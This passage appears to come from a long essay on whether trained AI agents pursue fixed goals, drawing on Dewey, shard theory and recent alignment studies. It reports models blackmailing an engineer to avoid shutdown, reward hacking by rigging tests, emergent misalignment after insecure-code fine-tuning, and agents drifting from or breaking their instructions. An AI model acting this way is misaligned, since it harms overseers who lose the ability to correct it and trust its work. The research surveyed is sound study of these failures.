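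Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition, on which an agent has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. They accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. They even apply the term to image classifiers, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, so having a goal in their sense does not require wanting anything. Later writers have used the term more strongly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), for example, says that the agent "has actually learned an incorrect goal". The CoinRun agent's behaviour alone does not justify that claim.

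The strong description is sometimes right. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights on cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights in this table come from their example, and the other two illustrate a later choice.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
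|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the first of the original three flights highest. If only the last two were available, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant would book the expensive night flight. The assistant has a utility function that does not change as it chooses but does not match Alice's preferences. We know it has such a function because its designers gave it one, whereas whether a trained network has one is the question at issue.

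Someone who watches the agent run past a coin may commit Dewey's psychological fallacy by concluding that it had been trying to reach the end of the level all along, including in training, when its behaviour could not have shown that preference. Langosco and colleagues admit that other goals might explain the behaviour, and claim only that a plausible goal exists.

The term does mark an important difference, because an agent that fails competently can do more damage than one that breaks down. For example, the agent with the bad guide would have lost less if it had stood still.

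### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Language models can also pick up a habit from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to get the values of two unknowns from a user before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to give the answer once it had all the values. Its weights had not changed, so the habit came entirely from the prompt.

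Fine-tuning can have much wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned language models on code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they used 6,000 examples, and a model trained this way will praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family, and none in models trained on secure code.

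They also trained models on insecure code framed as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, even though the code had the same vulnerabilities. So the effect depended on whether writing the code in that context was a helpful act (supplying a teacher with flawed examples) or a harmful one (slipping flaws into the work of someone who trusts you).

This parallels two of Dewey's claims, that conduct forms character and that what an act means is part of what the agent learns from doing it, except that the model's character seems to have existed already. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding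 it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. A person who becomes dishonest by lying develops that character through years of practice, whereas the model had apparently learned from its earlier training what a malicious assistant would be like, and fine-tuning made it act more like one.

The same research found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. That makes sense if the model in effect infers from the data what sort of character it is supposed to be. Someone who cheats at cards, in exams and on their taxes is more likely to be dishonest in general than someone who cheats only at cards.

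A defender of the expected-utility model could say that fine-tuning lowered the value the language model places on other people's welfare, and that this single change would show up everywhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is broad but varies greatly between questions. A single change might still produce this pattern if some answers depend more on that value than others. To test this, researchers would have to estimate the new value from the answers to some questions and use it to predict the answers to the rest.

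### Permission to cheat

A model can also learn bad behavior from rewards. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rigging a test to pass without fixing the program. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that models that learned to reward hack in realistic training also became misaligned in other ways.

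They found that the model learned much less of the other misbehaviour if its instructions during training said the shortcut was acceptable. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that it reduces misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

One explanation is that taking a shortcut with permission means something different from cheating, so a model rewarded for it does not learn to be a cheat. Another explanation makes no use of meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the paper whose subtitle begins "Instructing LLMs to misbehave", contains a simple mathematical model of it. Let T* be the rate of some behaviour that training rewards, Tₛ the rate at which the model already shows it under the training instructions, and k the fraction of any change that carries over to ordinary use. In simplified form, the change in ordinary use is then

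ΔT = k × (T* − Tₛ)

Suppose a model takes shortcuts 10% of the time and training raises the rate to 90%. Without special instructions, k is 1, so the rate in ordinary use also rises by 80 percentage points, to 90%. If the instructions ask for shortcuts and the model already takes them 70% of the time before training, training has to raise the rate by only 20 points. If half of that increase carries over (k = 0.5), the rate in ordinary use rises from 10% to 20%.

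Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), on eliciting traits during training, supports parts of both explanations. It finds that the instructions reduce the pressure on the model to change, but work only if their meaning fits the behaviour. The arithmetic also explains the instructed behaviour better than the wider misalignment, since a model allowed to take a shortcut has not been told to misbehave elsewhere.

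Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing an order to take shortcuts with a remark that shortcuts are acceptable. Before training, the order should make the model take shortcuts much more often, while the remark might hardly change how often it does. If the remark still prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, its meaning would explain much of the reduction.

The remedy may be less complete than it looks, because a model trained this way may learn to show the bad trait only when something in the context triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a similar warning about several common remedies in its subtitle. A disposition that appears only with the right cue is closer to Dewey's habits than to a goal that an agent pursues everywhere.

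Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. As with the coins, the examples alone did not determine a goal.

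### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to use this sort of influence deliberately. Anthropic's earlier models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

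The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This had surprisingly little effect, reducing misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15% on average across three tests. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be honest and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant behaved just as well as in the first set, but it tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

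The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate of misalignment was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.

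In another experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Few if any of these documents and stories concerned blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related tests, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The pragmatist account fits much of this. Training on reasons worked better than training on examples of the right choice in situations nearly identical to the test, even when the reasons came from advice about someone else's problem. If an agent learned only which outcomes to prefer, the examples should have worked best. The model's explanations also changed. A model that chose blackmail reasoned that it could not achieve its goal once it had been shut down. After the training on advice, a model with the same instructions wrote that its goal did not justify every means, and that how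 it pursued the goal mattered. The first model treated its goal as an isolated end, which is what Dewey criticized statesmen for doing, while the second considered the goal along with its means.

This result is not evidence that the model revised its ends in Dewey's sense, because the reasons reached the model through changes to its weights. The experiment also does not purely compare reasons with examples, since the better responses also differed in quality. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

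The behaviour before the new training gives some support to the other account. A model told to pursue a goal inferred that it had to go on existing, as Bostrom's argument predicts. But in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is harder for that account to explain, because the goal did not depend on the name, and a model that was simply maximising its achievement should have behaved the same way under any name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

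One set of extra instructions, described in the appendix, told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. When the researchers put these instructions before well-behaved responses during training, misalignment fell further. This fits the simple formula for inoculation above, because the instructions made bad behaviour more common at the start and so left more for training to correct.

### How far a lesson spreads

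Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test itself, but it also had the drawback of bringing no improvement on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none. Someone who saw only the blackmail results might have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had acquired a better goal, when much of what it had learned was to behave better in a particular kind of situation.

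OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved their results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them. If this holds up, reinforcement learning can instil something that lasts and applies widely, which is closer to the stable ends that the expected-utility model requires. But a broad set of good habits would produce the same result, and a model can behave consistently well without maximising anything.

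Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic about training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of the team's experience rather than an experimental result. It still carries some weight, because the team has had to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and Anthropic itself published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier.

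Together, these results are hard to explain with any simple theory. Training on six thousand examples of bad code changed how models talked about dictators, while training on ten thousand examples of good decisions only modestly changed decisions of almost the same kind. If each model had one utility function and training adjusted it, we would expect the effects of good examples to spread about as far as those of bad ones. The bad code should have affected little besides code if models had only separate habits.

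A pragmatist can say that what a model learns in training generalizes to whatever has the same meaning for the model. This explanation is circular if we can only tell what has the same meaning by seeing where the learning generalizes. Testing the claim requires predicting, before training, where it will generalize. Some progress is possible, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterward.

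## Evidence from inside networks and the shard view of values

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict some of a model's later answers from its internal activity, so looking inside a network may reveal things about its ends that its behaviour does not. Researchers' expectations about what they will find there should depend on how training shapes an agent. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of this called shard theory. It predicts that an agent's decisions come from many separate influences, each active only in some circumstances, instead of one utility function. This sounds a lot like Dewey's account of habit, but Pope and Turner also wanted to explain how rewards produce such influences.

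### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner first applied shard theory to people. Turner was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory with an example. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then assigns credit to the thoughts that came before the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles, the person has a shard, a learned influence that favours plans involving friends.

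Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing images of rubbish and commands to its arm, so the learning algorithm strengthens responses such as grabbing rubbish that comes into view. The network may not be processing anything about the button, so the robot does not automatically develop an interest in it.

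Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it is not true in general. In his corrected version, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This is close to the REINFORCE formula, so it is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what forms inside the network. For example, a robot could become more likely to grab rubbish without having any internal part devoted to rubbish.

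When several shards are active, each favours some plans over others. Shard theorists call this bidding, though the network need not contain anything like an auction. Suppose a robot has one shard for collecting rubbish and another for recharging. When the robot sees rubbish, the rubbish shard adds 4 to the score for picking it up and the recharging shard adds 2 to the score for going to the charger, so the robot picks up the rubbish. In an empty corridor, the rubbish shard adds only 1 to the score for looking for rubbish while the recharging shard still adds 2, so the robot goes to the charger.

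Some shards may be little more than reflexes. *Shard Theory*, an online reference page, suggests that others could be sophisticated enough to negotiate, which might explain why people act against their better judgement or change their values after moral reflection. A shard that plans ahead could also keep its rivals inactive. For example, someone who wants to save money may unsubscribe from a shop's emails to avoid temptation. If one such shard did this in every situation, the agent would end up with something like a fixed goal. Shard theory is therefore compatible with using the expected-utility model to describe some very capable agents.

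### Does a trained agent want reward?

Turner's essay makes two main claims. Turner argues that reward is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function measures how good outcomes are, while reward changes the agent. Turner also predicts that trained agents will not value reward above everything else. By Turner's definition, an agent optimises reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward with the task unfinished over having the task finished and getting no reward.

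Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not seek reward, because training equally favours seeking whatever always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the one red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Turner's argument weakens as training becomes more varied, because over thousands of different tasks, hardly anything accompanies every reward except the reward itself and perhaps doing what the instructions ask.

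Turner also argues that a robot that cares about putting rubbish away would refuse to press its own button, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead, and less rubbish would reach the bin. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, so an agent made of shards may still protect its goals.

Whether an agent aims at reward depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction clearly aims at reward. Even a simpler algorithm could train a network that learns to plan this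 way.

Language models complicate the matter further. According to the essay, Turner had not yet analysed them. Their pretraining data already includes text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. Cheating does not show that this has happened, because a coding agent that rigs a test might be seeking reward or might only be trying to make the test pass.

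The word "reward" causes some of the confusion. In a talk on the subject, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two demands people make of reward: that it supply simple signals for learning, and that it be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. The training formula guarantees only the first.

Critics' more basic complaint is that shard theorists have neither defined a shard precisely nor given a procedure for finding one in a network. In its loosest form, the theory is that networks learn different responses to different situations, which few machine-learning researchers would deny. It becomes more informative when its proponents specify which influences a given course of training will produce and where they will be active.

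### Shards and Dewey's habits

Shards and habits both come from experience. For Dewey, a newborn's crying acquires a purpose because adults respond to it with food. Shard theory explains how such a response could make crying more likely in similar situations, a mechanism that Dewey only outlined. But children also learn customs from the people around them, and language models learn from text in pretraining, so rewards explain only some of their dispositions.

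Shards and Dewey's habits both depend on context, but in different ways. A shard has little influence outside the situations that activate it, whereas Dewey thought that all of a person's habits affect every act to some degree. He called their combination character. When training on insecure code changes how a model talks about dictators, the result looks more like Dewey's character than like a shard for coding. A shard theorist could reply that training strengthened a shard for malice, which is active in both settings, but they would need a way to identify that shard beforehand.

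Conflict plays a larger part in Dewey's account than in the shard view. When two habits conflict, the person stops and deliberates. Shards can favour different plans all the time without making the agent pause, because it follows the plan with the highest score.

The conflict leaves the robot's two shards unchanged, and they stay that way until another reward changes one of them. In Dewey's account, deliberation alters a person's tendencies and sometimes produces an end that none of the original tendencies favoured. Pope comes closer to this in his reply to nostalgebraist, where he describes old values restricting or modifying a new one. But he explains less about how the change happens than Dewey does in his account of imaginative rehearsal.

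This difference matters for language-model agents because their weights usually stay the same during a task, so reinforcement cannot create a new shard partway through. If an agent changes course, a shard theorist would expect an existing shard to have become active, whereas Dewey would allow that the agent had formed a new end.

The coding agent that came to protect a module's odd behaviour could be compared with a copy that reads the same files but cannot write out any reasoning. If a shard for caution explains the change, the copy should also become cautious. If deliberation produced the goal of protecting the behaviour, the copy should adopt that goal less often. The test is imperfect because a copy that cannot reason in writing may also understand the files less well.

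### Inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find such influences inside a trained agent. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had 3.5 million weights and had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always within five squares of the top right corner. Turner supervised the work, and Grietzer later wrote *After Orthogonality*.

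Mini and colleagues first ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then fitted a statistical model to three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The model predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network pursued several goals and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

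One fixed utility function could produce similar behaviour. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 10 and reaching the corner is worth 6, and each loses 5% of its remaining value for every step the mouse must take to get there. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 3.6. Cheese 15 steps away is worth 4.6, so the mouse should go for the cheese. If the cheese is 25 steps away, it is worth only 2.8, so the mouse should go to the corner.

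Two details count against this function. It implies that the number of steps to the corner should matter, but that number on its own did not help to predict the mouse's choice. (The researchers did not test it together with the other distances.) Also, the mouse was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the routes were the same length. Walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to a mouse that knows the way, so this looks like a shard that becomes active when the cheese is nearby. The effect was small, though. Leaving out that distance reduced accuracy only to 81.7%, and the effect was zero or reversed in four of the twelve other networks the researchers analysed the same way.

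They next looked for signs of the cheese inside the network. About halfway through its calculations, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most probable move at the split changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carried the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

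Editing a single number could redirect the mouse. When the researchers set the number for a chosen spot in the maze to a high value in one channel, the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the mazes and averaged the per-step probability that the mouse would follow the shortest route to the chosen spot. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.695 per step, the probability of following the route for ten steps is only about 0.03. Putting real cheese at the chosen spot worked better than either edit, so the network must also have used cheese information that the researchers had not found.

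Mini and colleagues describe these edits as changing the goal the network pursued, but the edits may only have given it false information, just as moving a signpost sends travellers to the wrong town without changing where they want to go. In expected-utility terms, the edits may have changed the probabilities but not the utilities.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect. That makes sense if the difference means roughly "there is cheese here", because the network already has that information when the mouse can see the cheese.

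The researchers made a similar change for the corner, using a version of the maze in which the mouse could get further into the corner. Adding this change made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When they added the corner change and subtracted the cheese change together, both effects appeared. The two influences are therefore at least partly separate. Shard theory predicts this, but the two terms in the utility function above are also separate.

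### Characters inside language models

Researchers have studied language models' character traits, which probably affect what the models pursue. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it took on the role, then looked for the main ways these averages differed between roles.

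Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The most important dimension ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, and the models' usual assistant character was close to the consultant end. The researchers then measured the direction from the average role to the usual assistant and called it the Assistant Axis. The two models they checked had much of this structure before developers trained them to be assistants.

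Changing activity along the axis changed behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. They also kept activity from falling below its typical level on the axis. Without this limit, prompts that told a model to play a harmful character succeeded at least 65% of the time. The limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability.

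Lu and colleagues also followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The researchers call this persona drift. A model may change its manner with an upset user while pursuing the same end, so persona drift need not be drift in the sense used here.

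The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. This looks like a habit that responds to the present situation. But they predicted positions only from messages, and each message also reflected the earlier conversation. A better test would put the same last message after several different conversations.

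Another experiment found some effect of earlier turns. Models that had moved further from the assistant end while playing a role in the first turn were more likely to answer a harmful question in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role instructions were still in the context, so the models may still have been following them. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing demons gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but not what the new character wants.

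*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, offers a general account of how such characters arise. It proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, training the assistant to give a certain answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In shard theory, by contrast, training strengthens particular responses in particular situations. Persona selection makes it easier to see why training on bad code had such wide effects.

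Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and strongly affected misaligned behaviour. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This agrees with the other evidence that emergent misalignment draws on a character the model had already learned. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding features from pretraining than those that developed later.

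If they are right, the same network could fit either account of action. Fiction contains people who pursue one goal to the end and people who discover that they want something else, and a model may have learned to portray both. Marks and colleagues also consider that the story might control what happens. A model might treat a task as a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The change in the assistant's ends would then be drift, because it would come from the plot and not from anything the assistant had learned.

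In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would have to answer an easy probability question, and if it landed tails, it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favored the better outcome in many variants of the test, whereas the version before assistant training was usually close to even. The assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

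This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those preferences are active only in the assistant's own turns. It also does not fit neatly with the expected-utility account, in which an agent keeps its estimate of how a coin will land separate from its wishes. But if the language model treated the continuation as a way of deciding which task it would get, choosing "heads" would be an ordinary means to a preferred outcome.

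Dispositions can also conflict without producing anything like deliberation. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and corrected itself. They think the model had a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. In Dewey's terms, a habit prevailed over a conclusion the model had just reached.

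Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its assistant character explains. Programs such as AlphaZero learned goal-directed behaviour through reinforcement learning without any human character to imitate, so more reinforcement learning might give language models aims that don't belong to any character. The researchers had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

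### New facts and new weights

A network with several influences on its decisions can still act as if it had one fixed utility function. We can write the score for a plan *a* as

score(a) = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(a)

where fᵢ(a) is how much of some good the agent expects from the plan, and wᵢ is how much that good counts. The mouse may respond to both cheese and corners while both weights stay the same. Evidence of revision has to show that learning changed a weight, and not only the agent's expectations.

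Researchers could look for this by making the same internal change before and after a discovery. Suppose tidy code has a weight of 0.6 for the coding agent, and researchers have found a direction of internal activity that represents how tidy a plan will leave the code. Raising the rewrite's expected tidiness by 1 should raise the rewrite's score by 0.6. The agent then discovers that other programs depend on the old code. If it has only learned that the rewrite would break them, the same change should still add 0.6. If the change now adds only 0.3, tidiness itself seems to count for less.

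The result would need careful interpretation, because influences inside a network do not simply add up. Adding the cheese activity had no effect on a mouse that could already see the cheese, and strengthening an already strong signal in a coding agent might similarly have no effect. The researchers would also need the same controls as in any test for revision, such as a copy of the agent that had read unrelated text.

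Researchers could fail to find a single goal inside a network even if it has one. Mini and colleagues missed some of the cheese information in a network with only 3.5 million weights, and a large language model has thousands of times as many. Finding a direction that represents a goal also doesn't show that the model pursues that goal, since a model can represent the goal of a character in a novel without pursuing it.

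A simpler test of the robot requires no access to its network's internals. Someone could tell it there is rubbish behind a closed door. If its weights are fixed, that rubbish should count as much as rubbish in plain view, allowing for the effort of opening the door and any doubt about the report. If the robot understands the message but still goes to the charger, then goes for the rubbish as soon as someone opens the door, seeing the rubbish has probably activated a shard.

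## Experiments on long tasks and on agents given no task

Only experiments that continue past a single answer can show an agent changing its mind partway through a task. Most of these longer experiments look for goal drift, which researchers use to mean any departure from the goal in an agent's instructions. This meaning is broader than a change that no learning explains, because it also covers departures an agent makes for a good reason.

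### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. They gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read new prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the agent could not pursue both with the same money.

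In one version, the agent received 30 quarters of news reports and emails that favoured the other goal, but none told it to change its goal. The researchers measured the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks and compared it with the share in a run without pressure. If an agent invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 on the profit goal. Most of this drift disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. An agent with Russell's objective of satisfying its employer would behave this way, because it would treat emails from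 stakeholders as evidence of what the firm wants and give more weight to a blunter instruction. These scores are therefore no reason to think that the agents revised their ends.

In a harder version, the researchers told the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a means. For example, it might have to build the fund up to $5 billion before turning to emissions, and it had to notice for itself when it reached that figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did this after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never misdirected new money, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When the researchers also applied pressure and then asked it what its goal was, it named something close to the temporary goal in a large majority of runs.

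This looks like a means turning into an end. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the early quarters with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Then they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these messages. Random strings can't teach an agent to value profit, so the agents were probably copying their earlier messages regardless of content. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It is also weakened because an agent that copies nonsense can't operate the trading tools and gets a high drift score without favouring profit at all. Still, GPT-4o mini's behaviour is better described as drift, or as a habit formed within the task, than as revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a fixed end throughout the test.

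### Newer models and inherited records

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with the firmer instructions. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but seven newer models and variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had newer models continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the assigned goal when working on their own, continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a version with a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the old stocks.

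*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and the objects it concerns are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. The models that kept the old stocks look more like cases of binding drift, since they had the goal but did not apply it to the stocks they already owned.

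In another test, the agents sought profit for 15 quarters. Then, without announcing the change, the researchers rewrote the original instructions to say that the goal was to cut emissions. The agents nearly always followed one goal completely. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, and so did Qwen3-235B. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because it departs from the current instructions, although in the ordinary sense it was these agents that kept their end. The agents that switched did not revise their end in Dewey's sense, because they had learned nothing about the means or consequences of seeking profit.

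*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) suggests why a silent edit can redirect an agent. It found that models sustain a goal by frequently re-reading the task text, tracking their progress and selecting the next operation, without holding one lasting representation of the goal. But some models did not switch after the edit, so they are evidently also guided by the record of their earlier actions, even when it conflicts with the stated task.

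### Instructions that conflict with trained values

The fund managers received pressure but few good reasons. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents something closer to reasons. Each agent handled 12 requests in a small software project, under an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one project, the agent had to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. The code contained comments against this, ranging from casual remarks by colleagues to a notice that outside auditors had flagged the practice and the company could face major fines.

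GPT-5 mini almost always obeyed the instruction when there were no such comments and almost always broke it when there were. In another project, which put speed ahead of repeated security checks, it broke the instruction every time by the ninth request. Comments arguing the opposite way, against privacy or security, had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy under pressure.

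The case for revision is stronger here than in the trading experiments, because these agents had learned something about consequences. But a fixed utility function can also explain the results. The auditors' notice may only have raised the agent's estimate of the harm that raw records could do, in which case the agent would anonymise them without valuing privacy any more than before.

The asymmetry favours this explanation. If the agents had formed their ends from whatever reasons they met, arguments for dropping security should have moved them too, unless those arguments were weaker. Saebo and colleagues did not test how the agents would respond to a later comment saying that the auditors had withdrawn their complaint. An agent with fixed weights would go back to following the instruction, whereas one that had come to care more about privacy might hesitate.

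### Errors that vary from run to run

An agent can also fail without departing from its instructions in any particular direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a consistent part and a varying part. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between single results and the model's own average. Then

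Error = Bias² + Variance

and the share of error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose an agent should put $10 million into low-emission stocks, and researchers run the same quarter four times.

| Agent | Amount invested in each run | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
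| C | 6, 10, 6, 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Agent A might be pursuing the wrong goal. Agent B is equally far from the target on every run, but in no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a similar formula for probabilities.

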